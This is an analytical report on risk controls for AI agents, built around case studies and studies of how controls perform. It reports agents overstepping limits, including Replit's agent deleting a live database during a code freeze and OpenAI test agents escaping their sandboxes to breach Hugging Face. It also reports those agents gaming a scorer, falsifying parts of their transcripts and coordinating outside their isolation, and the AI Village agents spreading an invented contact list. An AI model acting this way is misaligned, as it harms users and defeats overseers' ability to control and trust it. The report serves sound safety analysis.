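Suppose a company has a stock agent that reports what server hardware it needs and a purchasing agent that orders it. The stock agent writes "ten servers, same as last time", and the purchasing agent looks up the wrong previous order. With a structured handoff, which is a form with a field for each required detail, the model number field would be blank and the purchasing agent would have to ask. If the mistake still gets through, the company can correct it before the order goes out.

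In the second tier, the purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers' agents in a marketplace. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example in which the buyer authorises the agent to spend up to $20,000. The negotiation takes several days, during which the buyer realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company cannot reverse the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

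Checking authorisation for every request, as the six cyber security agencies advise, would have prevented this. The marketplace could also require both agents to confirm the terms in a fixed format and impose a delay before the deal takes effect. Even with a fixed format, the agents may interpret a term differently. For example, one may treat "deadline" as the dispatch date and the other as the arrival date.

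*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 failure modes, including a similar mistake in which an agent misjudges whether an approval or its withdrawal takes effect before or after an irreversible action. It suggests fixing this in the model or in the mechanism that governs the exchange. Exchanges between agents from different organisations are still partly hypothetical. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, but people still represent the suppliers.

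In the third tier, the purchasing agent finds a cheaper supplier on the open internet. The supplier has a hundred good reviews, all from identities that a single agent registered, which is called a Sybil attack. Agent identities can be very easy to create. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. If the supplier takes the money and disappears, no marketplace can step in.

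### What the buyer can still control

When neither side can see or stop the other's agent, the controls that still work are those that act on the company's own agent.

| Control | Does it still work? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit checked at commitment | Yes | Cannot show that the goods exist |
| Human approval of large orders | Yes | The reviewer sees only the buyer's side |
| Access only to approved tools and connections | Yes | The agent can do less |
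| Treating the supplier's messages as untrusted | Partly | Filters can miss disguised instructions |
| Logs | Partly | They don't record why the supplier's agent acted |
| Emergency stop | Partly | It does not cancel an order the supplier has accepted |
| Reputation check | Only with reliable identities | One agent can write all the reviews |
| Reversal of a deal or joint testing | No | Both require the supplier's cooperation |

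A limit's design matters as much as its size. If the company allows $10,000 per supplier, an attacker posing as 50 suppliers could take $500,000. A $30,000 limit on the agent's total spending holds however many identities the attacker uses, because it doesn't depend on knowing who the supplier is.

Reid and colleagues see two ways for a company to operate an agent in open environments. The company can restrict the agent to a narrow task with few possible actions, which makes it safer but less useful. Or it can keep a general-purpose agent and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, though the infrastructure for these is largely immature.

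### When every agent passes its checks

An error can grow as agents repeat it to one another. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and a file system, were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found it took it as proof that the list was real. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. The agents searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them the list did not exist.

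Access limits would not have helped much, because the agents needed to create and read files for their work. Using models from different companies didn't stop the error either. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A check that compares two models' answers would miss those errors.

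The AI Village case began with a fault in one agent, so a more reliable model might have prevented it, but price collusion can happen without any such fault. If several sellers each tell an agent to maximise profit, each agent can learn that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its increases. Prices then settle above the competitive level, even though the agents exchange no messages, follow their instructions and stay within their permissions. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers, although these algorithms were not based on language models.

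Failures like this are hard to cluster because they arise from the way the agents respond to one another. No single seller therefore has a point at which to enforce a control. A seller also has little reason to look for one, since it profits at its customers' expense.

Grouping controls can hide differences in who is able to operate them. "Monitoring" could mean a seller's record of its own agent or a comparison of prices across the whole marketplace. The comparison is much more likely to reveal collusion, but only the marketplace operator can run it. The Singapore Consensus places such risks under its multi-agent stability principle, but a company still has to work out who can operate each control.

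Some controls do cover several risks. Structured handoffs reduce misunderstandings and cascading errors, limit the ways data can leak, and leave agents fewer channels for open collusion. Companies can also test all their agents together, for example by corrupting one agent's output and watching whether the others stop the error from spreading. These tests are resource-intensive because the number of possible states grows rapidly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results.

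### Problems that no single organisation can solve

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* ends its discussion of each tier with open problems that it places beyond any one organisation's reach. There are eleven, some of which overlap:

- **Identity:** no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents, and there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid.
- **Reputation:** no rating system in use both resists fake identities and corrects for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism.
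- **Emergency stops:** no operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and one that tried would have uncertain legal protection.
- **Dangerous concentrations:** nobody can monitor a whole population of agents for a few that are gaining too much capability or influence.
- **Testing:** there are no established methods for testing agents as a system, and few shared places for different organisations to do it.
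- **Compatibility:** vendors may adopt different standards, which makes it harder for their agents to use the same infrastructure.
- **Readable communication:** training for efficiency may lead agents to reason and communicate in ways that people cannot follow.
- **Incident data:** companies rarely publish the failures they discover internally.
- **Approval:** risk assessors have no good way to approve an agent whose possible actions nobody can list in advance.

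Let's Encrypt offers a precedent for solving the identity problem. This free, automated service issues the certificates that browsers use to verify websites, and it became almost universal. An equivalent for agents would need a trusted operator and funding. Reid and colleagues suggest a standards body with government support, but no such body has taken on the task.

### Controls for a system with several owners

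Organisations that cooperate still have to decide who operates each control. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) argue in *UGAF-ITS* that compact control libraries, including the Unified Control Framework, assume a system sits within a single enterprise, and that most AI-based transport systems don't. If a smart junction fails to detect a pedestrian, the carmaker can blame the roadside data, the roadside company can blame a model update from the cloud, and the cloud operator can blame the roadside settings. Each can show that it followed the rules as it interpreted them, but nobody has all the evidence.

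The Unified Control Framework covers supplier risks and document sharing with third parties. But it doesn't divide a control among several owners, so the criticism is largely fair.

Butt and colleagues merge 154 obligations from the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework into 12 controls. They merge two obligations only if both require the same action on the same thing, so checking a dataset's quality and checking it for bias remain separate controls. They assign each control to the vehicle, the roadside, the cloud or several of these, depending on where someone can enforce it and observe the evidence.

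Responsibility doesn't depend on location alone. Roadside sensors may produce the data while a transport authority has the legal duty to ensure its quality. The roadside operator must then produce a quality report, and the authority must accept it. Butt and colleagues call this arrangement an evidence exchange contract. The parties share items such as signed incident summaries and records of system settings, but keep their raw logs. A company that supplies a model but operates nothing has no role in this scheme. Butt and colleagues classify its responsibility as ambiguous and leave the solution to contracts.

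Butt and colleagues tested the method by running software on four deployments they had invented. The largest was a city junction with 12 AI components and three owners, and the smallest was a rural junction with two components and one owner.

| Deployment | Owners | Average coverage of the three sources | Documents, separate → shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| City junction | 3 | 91.7% | 37 → 20 |
| Motorway | 3 | 91.7% | 37 → 20 |
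| Bus corridor | 2 | 91.7% | 36 → 18 |
| Rural junction | 1 | 88.1% | 16 → 12 |

Coverage is almost the same with one owner as with three, so it does not show whether the method solves the boundary problem. The software identifies five chains of evidence that cross between vehicle, roadside and cloud in the two largest deployments. The owners can see from these chains where they need to cooperate, but not whether they would hand over the evidence after an accident.

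Other evidence is also weak. A version with eight controls had the same coverage as the version with 12, which Butt and colleagues prefer because it separates activities that have different owners. They state that all 154 obligations lead to a control, but their percentages for the city junction imply 141. They acknowledge that no independent experts have assessed the mapping and no transport operator has reviewed the scenarios.

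The remedy, an evidence exchange contract, also belongs to the second tier because it works only between parties willing to sign it. It would not help a buyer dealing with an anonymous supplier.

### How far ordinary controls go

A sceptic could say that businesses have long dealt with people they don't control by checking identities, limiting what each employee can spend, keeping records and signing contracts. If every company applied these controls wherever its agents interact with another company's, most of the danger might disappear without new institutions.

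Reid and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that companies can extend many existing practices to agents, such as having different people request and approve a payment. They also point out that a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet is routine because both countries follow a shared framework. This example supports the use of ordinary controls, but it also shows that some of them need an institution to support them.

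Current practice supports the sceptical view. Few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 deliberately connected agents to one another. Agents that dealt with the public usually had narrow tasks, and often only one was active at a time. One study they cite attributes about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents, which structured handoffs can reduce. In the case of the $20,000 purchase, one permission check at the right moment would have been enough.

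The opposing evidence comes mostly from experiments. Models leaked private information in about 40% of tests that involved summarising meetings, despite explicit privacy instructions. Adding one persuasive hostile agent to a debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In simulations of fisheries and pastures, models with neutral instructions usually exhausted the shared resource. The leakage and resource studies date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

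Identity checks and logs would not have prevented these failures, because an agent can leak data or overfish even when it is identified and its actions are logged. An ordinary control, a quota, could protect the fishery, but somebody needs the authority to impose it on every participant.

Ordinary controls probably prevent most losses to the company buying servers, especially if it limits total spending and checks authority before each commitment. They offer much less protection to people outside the deal, such as customers who pay inflated prices. Reid and colleagues cite no field comparison between companies that use only these controls and companies that also share monitoring and run joint tests, so the size of the remaining risk is unknown.

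## Short control lists tested against recorded incidents

A set of controls can be tested against past incidents by listing the steps of a real attack and checking which ones each control would have addressed. This is easier than comparing a year with the controls to a year without them, which few organisations can do. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to three attacks on the software supply chain, the outside code and build tools that go into a product. It compares the attacks with 73 controls that an earlier project had compiled from ten security frameworks.

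### Three attacks and 73 controls

The attackers used a different way in each time:

- In the SolarWinds attack, intruders added malware to a company's software during the build process. Thousands of customers installed the infected updates in 2020.
- The Log4j attacks exploited a flaw that a contributor had accidentally added to a popular logging library in 2013. It became public in December 2021.
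- In the XZ Utils attack, someone with a false identity spent more than two years gaining control of a compression tool and then added a backdoor. A Microsoft developer found it in March 2024, before the attackers had used it.

Two researchers read 106 reports on the attacks and matched each of the attackers' actions to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Rahman and Williams also used. The attackers used 114 techniques, only 12 of which appeared in all three attacks.

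Deciding which control counters which technique is a matter of judgement, so the team looked for links in four ways. It followed chains of published mappings, asked GPT-4o-mini about each possible pair, used ATT&CK's own list of mitigations, and collected the advice in the incident reports. These methods produced 4,366 different links, and the team kept the 235 (about 5%) found by at least three methods. This rule is stricter than the Unified Control Framework's, which links a control to a risk if the developers expect a "non-negligible" reduction. Two of the four methods rely on existing mappings of ATT&CK, so they could repeat the same errors.

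Hamer and colleagues scored each control by multiplying the number of attacks it addresses by the number of techniques it counters. The table shows their ten highest scores. The middle column shows each score divided by the number of attacks.

| Control | Techniques countered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 30 | 90 |
| System monitoring | 29 | 87 |
| Boundary protection, such as firewalls | 25 | 75 |
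| Monitoring of configuration changes | 11 | 33 |
| Automated scanning of each environment | 9 | 27 |
| Security design review | 6 | 18 |
| Updates to outside components | 6 | 18 |
| Control of information flows | 5 | 15 |
| Protection of stored information | 6 | 12 |
| Repair of vulnerabilities in order of risk | 4 | 12 |

The scores fall sharply after the top three controls, which are ordinary security measures. For agents, these three correspond roughly to least privilege, runtime monitoring and isolation. A company with a small budget could reasonably start with them.

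The ranking doesn't show how many techniques the three counter together, because they may counter many of the same ones. Depending on the overlap, the total could be anywhere from 30 to 84 of the 114 techniques. The greedy method would avoid this problem by counting only the techniques that earlier choices don't counter.

Counting the techniques a control affects also undervalues a control that blocks one essential step. If every route to the target passes through a single step, reliably blocking that step is enough to stop the attack. A control that does this would still score lower than one that makes 30 steps slightly harder.

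### What all ten frameworks missed

Hamer and colleagues found 37 controls that counter at least one technique from the three attacks. The next table shows how many of these controls appear in each of four frameworks. The last row gives the total for all ten frameworks combined.

| Framework | Controls in total | SolarWinds | Log4j | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST 800-161 | 44 | 68% | 71% | 69% |
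| NIST Secure Software Development Framework | 42 | 51% | 53% | 59% |
| OpenSSF Scorecard | 9 | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| SLSA | 6 | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| All ten combined | 73 | 92% | 91% | 90% |

The short frameworks have a narrower purpose, and their controls can still be well chosen. Two thirds of the Scorecard's controls were useful against the SolarWinds attack, compared with 57% of those in NIST 800-161. But a company that used only the Scorecard would lack most of the controls it needed.

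Three useful controls appear in none of the ten frameworks:

- automated scanning for unusual behaviour in every environment, including the ones where developers build and test software
- support for open-source projects, such as paying maintainers or funding audits
- partnerships for sharing information and help during an incident.

Automated scanning ranks fifth overall, so a lack of importance is unlikely to explain its absence. Open-source support is directly relevant to the XZ Utils attack, in which the attackers pressured the tool's maintainer for months until he accepted help from one of their false identities. Earlier research had recommended all three controls, so Hamer and colleagues conclude that the frameworks' compilers left out existing knowledge. A company that combined all ten frameworks would still lack these three controls.

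The study is limited to three famous attacks that the team chose and to what investigators discovered and published about them. Governance measures seldom counter a specific technique, so they tend to drop out of the ranking. Hamer and colleagues leave it to later research to determine how effective the controls are and what the attackers would have done if one had blocked them. They do report one control that worked in practice. Some Linux distributions, including Debian, released updates in stages, which reduced the number of systems that received the XZ backdoor.

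### From 20 characteristics of agents to six

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, used incidents to shorten a list about AI agents. Their paper, from October 2026, asks whether a company can tell from its existing logs how a change to an agent would affect risk. To decide which features of agents the method had to handle, they had two language models compare 20 candidate characteristics with 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks, and with 30 incidents from 2025 and 2026 in the AI Incident Database. They kept six:

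- approval gates, which stop or refuse risky actions
- partial records, because logs leave things out
- long tasks with many steps
- releases of new models
- shared state, such as a memory or budget that several agents use
- oversight cues, which let an agent tell that it is in a test.

The list consists mostly of reasons why evidence about an agent can mislead, so it is more useful to an assessor than to someone choosing controls.

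Zhao and colleagues selected six characteristics using three criteria. Each characteristic had to appear often in sources or incidents, remain a cause of risk despite current safeguards, and have a mathematical result in the paper. They call the last criterion "partly circular" because they designed their method around these characteristics, and they say the selection does not prove that these six matter most.

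The characteristics set aside include prompt injection, the workload of human reviewers, changes in the agent's environment, and variation in a model's output caused by the way a provider runs it. The method can represent all of these, but the paper has no separate result for them. The six characteristics are not a ranking of dangers. They leave out prompt injection, which OWASP put first in its 2025 list of risks for language models.

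The two coding models came from different companies and worked independently. The paper's account of the survey omits how often they agreed, which matters because the first criterion depends on how often the models found each characteristic in the sources.

Other studies of incidents show how much the choice of coder can matter. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For *The CASE Framework* (2026), language models examined 363 candidate incidents. One model given two versions of the instructions reached a kappa of 0.83, but two models from different companies reached only 0.643, so running one model twice had made the coding look more reliable than it was. After a person resolved the disagreements between the two companies' models, the number of incidents in the study rose from 50 to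 62.

Human coders have done better in some studies. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), two trained annotators each coded small samples of software issues and agreed with the lead researcher, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) had two researchers who each coded 139 incidents. Their agreement was 0.95 on how autonomous the agent was and 0.74 to 0.93 on the type of failure. The categories differ between studies, so the figures are only roughly comparable. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which links 451 records to OWASP's agentic list, reports no agreement statistics.

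Many incidents also fit more than one category, so *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* allows several labels per incident. The same problem arises when two well-known incidents are compared with the ten principles in the Singapore Consensus.

### The deleted production database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted data from a user's live (production) database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote publicly that an agent in development had deleted the data and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to Zhao and colleagues, who cite his post, Replit separated development databases from production databases only after the incident.

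Least privilege was the main missing control. An agent developing software needs test data and rarely needs permission to delete live records. With separate databases and separate credentials, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

The code freeze was in place but failed. The agent could still delete data, so nothing at the database enforced the freeze, which worked only as long as the agent complied. Eight of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* worried about this weakness in their own products. Logging and off switches would have helped less, because an agent can delete a database faster than a person can react. Whether the loss was permanent would depend on having a backup.

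Further written rules would have had the same weakness as the freeze. A company could tell the agent to respect the freeze, stay out of production and ask before deleting anything, and count these as three controls. But all three can fail at once if the agent ignores or misreads its instructions. Separate databases avoid this weakness because they don't depend on the agent's judgement.

Separation doesn't remove the risk entirely, because finished software eventually has to reach production. The danger then comes at release, when a person can review the change and staff can prepare a backup.

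### The breach of Hugging Face

The second incident involved far more controls. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off so the results would show the models' full abilities. Agents escaped the environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

The main sequence, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's own disclosure, was as follows:

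| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin to exchange messages through an internal service that supplies software packages. Some reach the internet, and an internal team notices. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop it. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the package service. OpenAI takes it offline, revokes credentials and closes the known weaknesses. |
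| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8–9 July | Agents find new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the breach. |

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did the work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with Greenblatt on contract from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

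Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

The table compares OpenAI's side of the incident with the ten principles.

| Principle | What was in place | What went wrong |
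|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Isolated environments with restricted networks | A shared service gave agents a way out |
| Traceable identity | One credential shared by many workloads | Agents also used it to exchange messages |
| Auditability | Transcripts of the agents' work | Agents falsified small parts of about 7% of those the investigators evaluated |
| Validated deployment | Tests before any release | The test environment was itself unsafe |
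| Adversarial resilience | A package service from an outside vendor | Agents found flaws in it that its defenders did not know about |
| Multi-agent stability | Separation between agents | Hundreds of agents worked together |
| Runtime assurance | Monitoring and alerts | OpenAI noticed the July attack only after it had ended |
| Interruptibility | Staff who could stop a test | They decided in June that they did not need to |
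| Legibility | Records of the agents' reasoning | They did not lead anyone to stop the attack in time |
| Human oversight | Staff who investigated alerts | Response leaders did not know about the message board in early July |

The models were deliberately run without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. Most of the other controls were present in some form but failed, so a checklist that ticked off each principle might have looked reassuring on 7 July.

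Several failures happened because the agents' isolation from one another and their isolation from the outside both depended on the package service. The service was meant to let agents install software without contacting the internet directly, but they also used it to find one another and to get out.

The June monitoring alert reached people who could have stopped the test, but they misjudged its importance. A stop mechanism adds little protection against a danger that staff don't recognise. One lesson in OpenAI's report is that prevention, detection and mitigation must be "robust and independent of one another".

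Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitoring detected the attack on its systems without help from OpenAI. OpenAI's internal controls lacked this kind of independence. But the attackers had already moved from one machine to several internal clusters over a weekend, partly by collecting credentials. Hugging Face then fixed the original weaknesses, replaced credentials, tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

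Safety filters on commercial AI models made the response harder. They blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack because the logs contained attack commands, so Hugging Face had to use an openly available model on its own computers instead. A risk-to-control mapping would list those filters as preventing misuse, but it would probably not record that they can also hinder defenders.

The breach also involved a hazard that none of the ten principles would reduce, an agent's inclination to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. OpenAI plans to change how it trains its models, as well as to tighten networks and improve monitoring.

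These conclusions rely heavily on information from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues focused on 7–13 July, didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, and allowed the company to redact non-public information. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The account of the missed warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI alone, although the company has little reason to invent evidence against itself.

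### Why hindsight flatters controls

Almost any control looks sufficient once the full story is known, so it is easy to overestimate what one would have prevented. Separate credentials, a prompt response to the June alert or a stricter network would each seem to have prevented the breach. OpenAI's repairs in early July addressed the weaknesses responders had found. Someone writing up the June incident on 6 July could reasonably have concluded that these would have been enough, but within days of the repairs agents had found other weaknesses.

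Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of error in an experiment where an agent worked in a simulated command-line environment and a second model scored the risk of each action. An approval gate refused actions that scored above a threshold but let the agent try something else. Harm meant breaking a rule of the environment, for example by changing files outside the permitted folders.

They used 7,200 recorded runs without a gate to predict how often harm would occur if every refusal ended the run, then tested the gates live.

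| | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with harm, no gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Predicted, if a refusal ends the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Measured, when the agent can try again | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Both gates reduced harm in the live test, but by less than predicted from the records. The looser gate achieved little more than half of its predicted reduction. Under a rule allowing up to 25% harm, the company would have approved this gate based on the records but rejected it after the live test.

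People make the same assumption when they read an incident report and decide that human approval would have stopped the agent. The report shows the route the agent took, but not the routes it would have tried if blocked. The experiment used fairly small models that were not trying to evade oversight, so the error could be larger for agents as persistent as those in the Hugging Face breach.

Vague controls are the easiest to judge effective in hindsight. "Human oversight" could mean anything from reviewing one alert a week to approving every command, so a reader can always imagine a version that would have worked. The test is fairer if somebody writes down the configuration before looking at the incident. For the deleted database, that might be "a person approves any deletion of live data". The timing of the list also matters. The Replit deletion was public long before the Singapore Consensus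 appeared, so it is unsurprising that the principles cover it.

Looking only at incidents also hides how often companies without incidents lack the same control. Suppose 90% of companies keep no inventory of their agents, and an inventory makes no difference to safety. About 90% of incidents will happen at companies without one, and an investigator could easily blame its absence. To find out whether an inventory matters, the investigator needs to know how many companies without one had no incident.

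Near misses would help, because they include cases in which a control worked. *The Agent Incident Registry* records some attempts and safety failures that harmed nobody, and keeps them separate from cases with real consequences. But public records often lack the detail needed to show why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that reporting systems rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. The METR investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which few outsiders get.

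According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigators to go further and examine whether misbehaviour stems from particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

### Whether control sets lower incident rates

The most useful evidence would compare incident rates at similar organisations with and without a set of controls. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that companies can be certified against, could eventually allow this comparison. But in March 2026, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford said in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* that no large, long-term study had compared organisations using technically specific frameworks with those relying on broader governance. He said that AIUC-1 was still in early adoption and that the field was too young for a controlled study.

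Koyejo's lab contributed to a briefing by the group behind AIUC-1, and he co-founded a company that has published a case study on AI security controls. His caution is more convincing because he has an interest in showing that such controls work. He reported that early adopters had faster procurement, clearer audit preparation, and fewer obstacles when deploying agents in regulated settings. These benefits can be worth paying for, but he did not report a lower incident rate among them.

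He also compared technical controls for agents to multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. He said it had reduced breaches in ways that policy commitments could not. Multi-factor authentication scores 4 in Hamer and colleagues' ranking, against 90 for role-based access control. The two views are compatible because the ranking concerns three unusual attacks, and a control can prevent many ordinary breaches while countering few of the techniques on a list.

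Surveys show that AI failures are common. In an EY survey cited by Help Net Security, 64% of companies with turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures. The AIUC-1 briefing reports that 80% of surveyed organisations had seen risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorised access to systems. Neither figure separates companies with strong controls from the rest, so the surveys don't show what prevents these failures.

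Adoption has continued since March. Zhao and colleagues cite an August 2026 announcement that the coding company Cursor had earned AIUC-1 certification, and one from February that the voice company ElevenLabs had obtained insurance for its agents. Certification means an assessor accepted the company's controls, and insurance means an insurer was willing to price the risk. Researchers would have to follow these companies and comparable ones over time to learn whether either is associated with fewer incidents.

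Insurers are well placed to collect the data because they inspect customers' controls and later see their claims. According to Zhao and colleagues, insurability and premiums already depend on technical due diligence. Insurers also need to record how much each customer's agents are used, because a company whose agents perform a million tasks will probably have more incidents than one whose agents perform a thousand. Even then, the required controls could look more effective than they are, because companies that pass an inspection may have been more careful to begin with. One fault could also produce many claims at once if many customers use the same model or cloud service.

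Serious incidents are also rare, so a comparison needs many companies. Suppose 2% of companies have one each year and a control set halves that to 1%. By a standard calculation, a one-year study would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A single company can get an answer sooner by counting smaller, more frequent failures, such as attempts to use forbidden access. It could apply a control to a random half of its agents' tasks and compare the two halves, much as Zhao and colleagues compared their gates. This would measure the control's effect on small failures within a few weeks, but the company would still need to check whether fewer small failures also mean fewer serious incidents.
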